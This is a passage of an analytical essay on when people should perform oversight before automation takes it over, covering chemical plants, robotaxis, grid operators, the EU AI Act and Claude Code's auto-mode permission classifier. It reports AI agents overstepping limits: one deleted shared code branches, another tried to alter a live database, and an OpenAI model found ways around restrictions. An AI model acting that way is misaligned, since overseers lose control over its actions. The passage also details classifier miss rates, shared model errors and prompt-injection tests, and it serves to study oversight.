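Suppose an operator restores the cooling after two minutes, but the device would have logged the failure after three. On the lists, the device would appear to have missed a failure that it never had time to catch. The owner therefore has to work out what the device would have done if the operator hadn't acted, much as Waymo did with its recorded takeovers. He also needs somebody to judge which entries were real failures without knowing who or what reported them.

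### Failures that both miss

Detections often aren't independent, because a failure that is hard for people to notice is also hard for the device. Suppose 12 failures are obvious, and the operators and the device both catch all of them. Another 20 are subtle, and the operators catch four while the device catches a different three. The lists still contain 16 and 15 failures with 12 in common, so the formula still gives a total of 20 failures. The actual total is 32, including 13 that both the operators and the device missed.

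If people and the automated system rely on the same thermometer and it sticks, neither catches the failure. The two lists of what they caught would look the same however many such failures there were. The display and alarms for Tank 912 at Buncefield shared a gauge in this way.

The formula can also give too high a total, because the lists overlap less if the device is best at catching what people miss. The owner can't tell from the two lists alone whether the total is too high, too low or correct. He needs a third source that doesn't use the same readings, such as maintenance records or a physical check of the cooling valve after each batch. He can also plant faults of the kind he suspects both the device and people would miss.

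### Why advice spoils the human baseline

In a parallel run, the operators don't see what the device has found. Suppose the owner skips this stage and shows them its alerts from the start. They act on all 15. They also look less carefully because they expect the device to warn them, so they find only two of the four other failures they would have caught without it. Their total is 17, one more than before, and the owner may conclude the alerts helped.

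But now the operators have caught 17 failures and the device has caught 15, all of which the operators also caught. The formula gives 17 × 15 / 15 = 17 failures in total, so the owner would conclude that the operators had caught every failure. In fact there were 20 failures, and the operators and the device both missed the same three.

He also can't recover the human baseline from this record. The operators would have caught some of the 15 failures without an alert, but nobody knows which. He could withhold the advice during randomly chosen simulator exercises. That would show what the operators can do without it now, after getting used to it, which may be less than they could do before. (Withholding a real warning during a real batch would be hard to defend.)

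Bainbridge also argued that people who follow a computer's advice react more slowly than people who work out for themselves what to do, and that they get no practice in thinking. She cited a study in which a computer aid made the whole system perform worse, because the operator still made the decisions and had the extra work of checking the computer. So the advice stage between watching and acting may do harm. The owner should measure his operators' performance before they see any alerts, and he should have a reason for how long he keeps the advice stage.

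### Thirty-five days at a Japanese chemical plant

A plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, then owned by the chemicals company JSR, went through several of these stages with a control function. It makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. At one distillation column, operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional automatic control couldn't do this well, partly because rain and snow disturbed the column.

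JSR worked with Yokogawa, a maker of industrial control systems, which trained an AI on a simulation of the plant. Yokogawa (2022) describes how the companies then checked the AI against past operating data and live readings, and asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the valve settings they accepted, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a report that Yokogawa sponsored.

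The AI set the valves itself for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, and nobody had to take over. All the product met its specification. The companies kept the existing interlocks and emergency shutdown systems, which did not depend on the AI, and operators could switch the AI off. ENEOS Materials, which now owns the plant, formally adopted the AI the following year, and Yokogawa (2023) reports that it used 40 per cent less steam than manual control. The AI has now run for more than four years.

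All these results come from the companies that sell or use the system, and the steam figure compares it with earlier operation, not with a similar column still under manual control. They are still decent evidence that a plant can hand over a control function in stages, but much weaker evidence about an oversight function. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, six months of advice would give operators about 17,000 chances to compare the AI's judgement with their own, whereas six months of advice about cooling failures at a single reactor would probably give them no chances, because such failures are so rare.

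The test also did not show that the plant could do without its separate safety systems. By the rule of three, 840 hours without a takeover are compatible with needing one as often as every 12 days. A new version of the AI replaced the tested one that April, so strictly speaking the 35-day record applies only to the old version.

The operators could stop the AI, but apparently felt they needed permission. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's team recalls several phone calls during the 35 days from operators asking whether they could stop it. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. They later became comfortable with it, and the team now puts its reliability at 100 per cent, a belief that leaves little reason to keep checking it.

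The team also said it had not worried about the test, because the plant could return to normal control. But conventional control had never managed these two valves, so somebody would have to adjust them by hand again. A manager at the plant's owner said the retirement of experienced staff was one of the industry's problems. After four years, some of the people on shift may never have run the column themselves. If a new version of the AI performs badly, the plant can reinstall the previous version, which is easier than going back to manual adjustment.

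### Robotaxis without monitors

The robotaxi industry has handed over an oversight function by removing the people who rode in its cars to watch the software drive. Tesla opened its service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with safety monitors on board. It removed them in January 2026, according to UA.News' *Tesla launches robotaxi service in San Antonio*, but other reports suggest a slower change.

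A video of an early ride showed a second car following the robotaxi, although nobody had officially confirmed why (BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City*). By an outside tracker's count, the number of cars running without a monitor reached eight and then apparently fell to four, out of 37 in the city (Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut*). In late August 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the full change seemed to have only just happened.

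*Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that Tesla announced on 3 September that its robotaxis had driven more than a million miles without a monitor on board, up from 380,000 in late July. Even if there were no severe crashes in those miles, the rule of three would exclude only severe-crash rates above about one in 330,000 miles. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a critic's newsletter, uses federal crash reports to claim that the company's robotaxi crashes have risen faster than its mileage.

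Neither figure shows what the monitors had been catching. To learn that, Tesla would have to analyse each intervention, as Waymo did. Tesla could also have compared cars with and without monitors during the months when both drove around Austin, but the comparison would have been fair only if the company had chosen at random which cars ran without a monitor and sent them all to the same places. If it gave the easier trips to the cars without monitors, those cars would look safer than they were.

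People can also make things worse by taking over. Tesla lets remote operators drive its cars, and at least two have crashed while being driven this way, each with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. In July 2025, a monitor asked for help, and the remote operator sped up, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026, another remote operator drove into a construction barricade at about 9 mph (Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*). Two low-speed crashes don't show that remote driving is dangerous in general, but a company that relies on remote operators as a fallback should measure how well they drive.

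Tesla has since made it harder to return to human driving. Its Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so a person in the car can't take over. The company opened public rides in it in Austin in September 2026 and in Dallas on 19 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). Tesla can still return to an earlier stage, but it has to change the car first. For tests in Detroit that began the same month, it fitted the cars with temporary steering wheels and used human drivers (The Machine Record's *Tesla began testing approximately two dozen Cybercab robotaxis on public roads*).

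In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways because several had driven into active construction zones, which the state called an "imminent hazard". Waymo then suspended freeway trips nationwide. It also filed two safety recalls to improve how its cars handle closed lanes and junctions where a person is directing traffic, according to Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty*. Waymo had earlier stopped service in San Antonio for five months after cars got stuck on flooded roads.

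In both cases, the company withdrew the cars from the conditions they couldn't handle. This can be better than putting people back on watch, especially if they have lost their skills or the machine fails too suddenly for them to help. It is only possible where those who rely on the service can do without it for a while. A reactor's owner could similarly stop making one product and keep using the device for the others.

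### What people forget

Bainbridge's 1983 paper explains why taking over a process is hard for someone who has only been watching it. Without practice, operators get worse at judging when to move a control and how far. A formerly expert operator may therefore make the process oscillate, as a beginner would, and then can't easily tell whether the fault or her own handling is causing the oscillation.

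A person who takes over from an automatic controller in an emergency lacks a sense of what the process has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this sense, but an emergency leaves no time for that. The controller may also have hidden the problem by compensating for it until it no longer could. Because people usually take over when something has already gone wrong, they need more skill than on an ordinary day.

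Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Doing so gave the operators some practice at controlling it themselves.

Her argument matters most where people have to keep the process running. An aircraft, for example, can't stop in mid-air, so somebody or something has to keep flying it. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she thought the plant should shut down automatically. She considered a reliable automatic response essential for failures that develop within seconds. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process.

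The owner can test whether his operators are losing their skills if he chooses the right comparison. *The generative paradox* (Trifonov and Levit, 2026), a position paper on AI in education, distinguishes between losing a skill, never acquiring it, and doing better only while help is available. To detect a loss, the owner needs each operator's unaided results from before the device arrived and from after she has used it for a while. To find out whether new operators are failing to learn, he has to compare people who trained with the device and people who trained without it. A fall in the yearly average might only mean that two veterans retired or that the test became harder.

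The experiments that Trifonov and Levit cite are mostly about learning. In one field experiment, students with unrestricted access to AI did better at mathematics while they had it and worse shortly afterwards without it, although a tutor designed with teachers' advice largely avoided this. In another study, developers who learned an unfamiliar programming library with AI assistance later understood it less well and were worse at debugging, on average. But a carefully designed AI tutor substantially improved learning in undergraduate physics. These results are a reason to worry about how new operators train with a device. They are weaker evidence that experienced operators will forget what they already know, and none of the experiments involved people in a control room.

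Trifonov and Levit also cite two studies, totaling 698 participants, in which AI assistance improved people's logical reasoning but people substantially overestimated their performance. If operators make the same mistake, the owner can't find out by asking them whether they could take over.

### Seventy-two hours without AI

One proposal would require chemical plants that use AI to show through drills that they can run for 72 hours without it. Each plant would list in advance the conditions for switching the AI off, such as corrupted sensor data, unstable control, or an operator's judgement that something is wrong. Control room operators could then switch it off without waiting for approval, which might have made the phone calls at Yokkaichi unnecessary. The drills would measure how long people took to bring the process under stable manual control (perhaps with a target of 30 minutes), how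 many errors they made, and what share of the staff had taken part.

After a real failure, people would run the process, and the AI would return either silently or as an adviser. Running it silently is better because the owner would learn what people could do without the AI's advice.

The proposal includes a hypothetical case in which a high-pressure distillation column has relied on AI for three years. The AI begins to recommend more aggressive settings, and the staff switch it off. They expect to stabilise the column within 15 to 30 minutes, but find that it could take much longer, and a junior operator realises that his only experience of running the column without the AI comes from training slides. The scenario is plausible, and a plant could use it as a script for its own exercise. But it contains no data from a real plant, so it can't show how common the problem is or how much drills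 would help.

The 72-hour figure is somewhat arbitrary, but it covers six 12-hour shifts, so a plant could hardly pass by relying on one veteran. A drill that long would be expensive. If the AI at Yokkaichi saves 40 per cent of the steam, three days of manual control would use about two-thirds more steam than three days with the AI. A drill on a live process would also be risky, because the people running it may be out of practice, which is what the drill is meant to reveal. The plant should therefore start with a simulator and move to the real process only in calm conditions, with its automatic shutdown systems working.

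A long drill makes most sense where stopping is dangerous or where other people depend on the output, such as a water supply. The reactor's owner can choose not to start the next batch, so his operators need only show that if the device fails mid-batch, they can notice and make that batch safe in the time the chemistry allows.

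## Does the order hold when AI is the overseer or the thing overseen?

A chemical reactor may go two years between cooling failures, but an AI agent's actions can need checking as often as every minute. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, it used to ask for the user's approval before running a command or changing a file. In 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, which hands these decisions to a classifier, an AI model that reads a proposed command and allows or blocks it.

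People performed this oversight function first, and a machine took it over later. The large number of decisions favors having people go first, because a user may approve more commands in a week than a reactor operator sees cooling failures in her career. But it also wears people out. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), developers responding to the prompts have to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents produce actions and outputs faster than users can meaningfully review them, and that long use of AI weakens the skills needed for reviewing.

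### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93 per cent of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97 per cent. Either the check was mostly unnecessary or people had stopped making it, and we can't tell which from the approval rate. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refuses only those will approve 99.9 per cent, and someone who never reads the prompts will approve 100 per cent, both higher than the rate for Claude Code's users.

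Anthropic separated the two explanations by planting faults, much as airports do with baggage screeners. Through a research vendor, it paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Anthropic also ran the classifier on the same commands. It published the totals and the number that only one side caught, and the other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

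| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier caught 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. The human testers caught 13.6 per cent, so most of them weren't really checking. Their catch rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, a decline that resembles the one in the vigilance experiments.

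The testers had none of their own work at risk, so a developer working on her employer's database might read more carefully than they did. Anthropic also sells the product it was testing. But users' behaviour suggests the same conclusion, since a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission prompts switched off.

Users do push back on plans, rejecting 39 per cent of those Claude Code presents for approval. Many of those rejections may be about how to do the job rather than danger, but they show that people still read plans. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers and then studied online discussions among others. They similarly found that developers put much of their supervising effort into planning and handed some of the rest to other agents.

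The check is still necessary. Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes an agent that deleted shared code branches after misreading an instruction, and another that tried to alter a live database. These incidents show that the danger is real, but they don't show how common it is.

Wrong blocks could explain some of the other evidence for the classifier. At Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, about 10 per cent of sessions include at least one block, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the classifier is useful. But in Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier wrongly blocked one harmless command in 250. At that rate, a session of 26 harmless commands has about a one in ten chance of at least one block.

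In another test, an outside firm hid malicious instructions in material the agent would read. With auto mode on, none of 720 attacks on Anthropic's newest models succeeded. Without it, only about one attack in 1,100 succeeded, so there were almost no attacks left for the classifier to stop.

### How the classifier performs

Claude Code can read files and edit those inside the project without the classifier's approval. Most other actions first go through a fast yes-or-no filter that errs towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the same model checks it again and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic measured the classifier's errors on three sets of actions.

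| Test set | Error counted | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff's sessions | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went too far | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false interventions but also lets through more of the dangerous actions. A false block does little harm here, because the agent usually finds another way to do the task, whereas a false intervention at the reactor loses the owner a batch. When false interventions do so little harm, an owner could reasonably accept more of them to catch more dangerous actions. Anthropic chose to have fewer false blocks instead, presumably because frequent blocks would annoy users enough to make them switch the check off.

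The 17 per cent figure is the most relevant and the least certain. It comes from only 52 actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed change has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the record of earlier versions.

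Those 52 cases are also the best argument for having people do the oversight first. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. Engineers can invent an obvious case of data theft, but they would struggle to invent the many ways a helpful agent misreads what someone wanted. Collecting cases this way is also a weakness, because it misses dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

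The other measurements didn't require people to do the oversight before it was automated. Anthropic planted so many dangerous commands in one study that a single reactor, with one cooling failure every two years, would take more than 2,000 years to have as many failures. The company could have run that study before it released the agent and learned how few dangerous commands its users would catch.

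Anthropic also had an AI model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The model rated 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval, and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode, as involving serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. The lower rate in auto mode supports the classifier, but users chose which mode to work in, and those who choose auto mode may give the agent different work.

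Anthropic first released auto mode as a research preview, and *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended it only for isolated environments. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the user gets the approval prompts back. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In its earlier account, it concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for somebody who checks every action carefully.

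Mitchell and colleagues would object that the classifier beat a badly designed human check. They want developers to add deliberate pauses and displays that help people follow what the agent is doing, and employers to rotate reviewers and train them to recognise fatigue. The objection is fair because Anthropic compared the classifier with its ordinary prompts, not the best possible human check. But someone would still have to show that a redesigned check makes people more than six times as good at catching dangerous commands, which is the improvement needed to match the classifier.

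### Errors that both models make

The classifier that Anthropic described ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so one Claude model was judging the actions of another. Two similar models may both misread an ambiguous request as asking for a harmful action, in which case the agent would take the action and the classifier would allow it. A chemical engineer using layer of protection analysis would hesitate to give such a safeguard full credit, because it may share the fault that led to the harmful action.

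Shared errors also limit what a second AI overseer can add. Suppose the first one misses 17 per cent of dangerous actions and the owner adds another that is equally good. If their misses are unrelated, about 3 per cent of dangerous actions will get past both, but if they always make the same mistakes, 17 per cent still will.

Anthropic tries to keep some errors from spreading by limiting what the classifier sees. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it that an action is safe. It also doesn't see the files and web pages the agent has read, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse on overreaching actions when it could see this material. But without it, if the agent proposes to delete a particular job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the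 name or made it up.

These precautions don't help if the two models have the same poor judgement, and Anthropic's published figures don't measure how often that happens. The classifier missed 17 per cent of the real actions but only 5.7 per cent of the invented ones. Shared judgement could explain the difference, because a Claude model had chosen the real actions. But the invented actions were attempts to leak data, which may be easier to recognise than an overeager reading of a vague request. The study with 1,053 testers can't settle the matter either, because its dangerous commands were planted rather than chosen by the agent. One way to find out would be to give the 52 real actions to an equally capable classifier from another company.

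A person might seem a safer second overseer because people and AI models make different mistakes. In Anthropic's study, though, people refused 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked and only 5 per cent of those it allowed. The study also provides a check on the capture-recapture formula from the previous section, because here the true total is 1,053. The formula gives

143 × 937 / 137 ≈ 978,

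which implies that people and the classifier both missed 35 commands. They actually both missed 110. The commands that were hard for one were often hard for the other, and adding a person to the classifier would have raised the share caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

A safeguard that uses no AI is less likely to share a model's errors. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) cites an international technical report on AI and functional safety that covers non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment. The equivalent for a coding agent is an account without permission to delete the live database, so the agent can't delete it even if it badly misjudges what the user wants.

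### When the next model behaves differently

OpenAI judged the need for oversight from incidents. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes a model that can work on its own for very long periods. A limited group inside the company was using it under monitoring when it began to take unwanted actions that pre-deployment tests had not revealed. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it.

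If people had watched only the earlier models, they would have seen little need to guard against this behaviour. Their evidence would have been sound for those models but misleading about the next one. This is a serious problem for the human-first order, which assumes that the machine will later watch the same thing people watched. A reactor's owner can change his recipe too, but he usually knows roughly how he has changed it, whereas a company that trains a new model has to find out how the model's behaviour has changed.

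Frequent new versions also leave little time for a trial. If a company replaces its model every three months, one site can run a version for its whole life without a serious incident and, by the rule of three, rule out only rates above 12 a year. The same version may run at 1,000 sites at once, and if none of them had a serious incident, the limit would fall to about one per site every 80 years. But that limit may be too low, because one flaw in the shared model could cause incidents at many sites together.

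OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs, and added an automated monitor. It had found that each step of a run can look acceptable while the steps together lead to something nobody would approve. A person who approves one command at a time could miss this even if she reads every prompt, and she can't watch a run that lasts days. The monitor therefore reviews the whole run. It can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to let the model continue.

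OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low in severity. OpenAI then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

OpenAI gives no catch rate or false-alarm rate, so its results can't be compared with Anthropic's. The replays covered only misbehaviour that somebody had noticed the first time. Because OpenAI both retrained the model and added the monitor, the quiet weeks don't show how many problems the monitor prevented.

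Still, the incidents were good evidence that the model needed some form of oversight. OpenAI had no reason to have people monitor the model for a long time to confirm this, particularly since they could not have kept up. The approach was defensible because access was limited, which let the company see the failures before many people depended on the model. Waiting for incidents after a wide release would be much closer to what the American railroads did.

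Recorded cases remain useful when the model changes. A company can cheaply run old incidents and planted faults through a new version of its classifier, but measuring people again requires new testers because the old ones know how the test works.

### Power grids and other networks

Power grid operators must keep generation and consumption balanced at every moment without overloading any line. Sharma and Pursiainen propose dividing this work between people and AI by speed and consequence. They would let AI act alone where people are physically too slow, such as balancing loads within milliseconds, provided engineers have assured its safety by design. People would supervise routine operation and could override the AI. The AI would need a person's approval for actions that could do major harm if wrong, such as restoring service after a failure. In a crisis, people would set the goals and limits.

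This approach resembles the function allocation method that Pulliam and colleagues wrote for nuclear plants, and it doesn't include a period in which people perform each function first. Sharma and Pursiainen argue from regulations, standards and research on crises. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) cover power grids, railways and air traffic. They want AI to support human decisions without replacing them, and they want its behaviour monitored continuously. They too propose a design without testing whether it prevents accidents.

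Some evidence comes from real control rooms. GridOptions, a tool at the Dutch grid operator TenneT, checks up to 24 hours ahead for power lines that might become overloaded and suggests several ways to prevent it. The operators make all the decisions. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested it with all eight senior operators who use it. All eight completed every set task, four without any help, and they reported moderate trust in AI. The three who also rated the tool found it easy to use and hardly any extra work.

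But the AI never offered a poor solution during the test, as Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge. The test therefore shows that operators can use the tool, but not that they can oversee it. Including a few bad suggestions would have given a first estimate of how often operators catch them, though a rough one with only eight operators.

For decades, staff at Switzerland's grid operator, Swissgrid, activated control energy, the reserve power that corrects an imbalance. Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* describes how the company introduced an AI tool to advise them, but they hardly used it, partly because it took too much time. Swissgrid brought in interns to help increase its use. Between January and May 2025, the company turned the tool into an autopilot that activates the energy itself, while operators regularly check the results.

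That looks like a human-first order with an advice stage in the middle. However, Steiner, who works in Swissgrid's communications department, says the advice stage aimed to get people to use the tool as much as possible, and high usage doesn't show that the advice was right. The autopilot also automates a control function and leaves oversight to people. Steiner gives no figures on errors or on how often operators have had to step in.

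### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including safety components used in running road traffic and supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reprints the text of Article 14, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it safely. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. For some biometric identification systems, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with certain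 exceptions.

Under Article 14, a company may automate a function from the first day, without having people perform it first, as long as people can oversee the system once it is running. If people do perform the function first and the trial succeeds, the company must still meet this requirement later. A final stage in which the machine acts alone and nobody can interrupt it would be hard to reconcile with Article 14.

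The law regulates automated oversight more strictly than much other automation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, explains in its preamble that an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. A system meant only to optimise performance or automate a task doesn't count. So an AI that monitors an electricity network for danger could be a high-risk system, while one that only finds the cheapest reserve power might not be. An owner who automates the monitoring would then have to assign people to oversee the AI.

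These duties don't apply yet. The amendment moved the start date for stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The law firm VdA gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI that is built into products or serves as their safety component. According to the amendment's preamble, the delay is partly due to the late preparation of the technical standards that companies need in order to comply.

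### Testing the human overseers

Langer and colleagues describe two ways to check whether a company complies with Article 14. An auditor can use a checklist, which covers whether the overseers were trained and told about over-reliance, and whether there is a stop button. Or the company can have people oversee the system for a set time and count how many of the system's errors they detect and correct. The checklist takes little work, but a company can satisfy it with oversight that doesn't work. Claude Code's permission prompts would do well on many such checklists, since the agent waited for an answer and the user could always refuse. Yet the prompts caught little, which only the test with planted commands showed.

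*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), collects other cases in which people had the authority to intervene but did not use it well. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but they had too much work and too little training, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides. The paper also cites an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending were no more likely to follow an AI system designed to reduce bias than one that wasn't, and tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness.

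An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, written while the Act was still a proposal, called for the law to require randomised trials of human oversight for high-risk systems. It argued that if people couldn't prevent a system's harmful biases, nobody should deploy it in that form. This goes further than asking whether people should perform the function before a machine does, because it also requires evidence that human oversight works.

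The main objection is cost. Langer and colleagues point out that such studies need specialists, that the results may not carry over from one workplace to another, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat them. A new version of the AI or a change of staff could make the last result out of date. They suggest starting with the checklist and running an experiment only where it leaves doubt. That would keep costs down for small firms, but an auditor who found that Claude Code had a clear approval prompt, a trained user and a working stop button might have had no doubts, and so run no experiment. It would be safer to base the decision on how much harm a missed error could do, and to require a test with planted errors wherever a company relies on a person to prevent serious injury.
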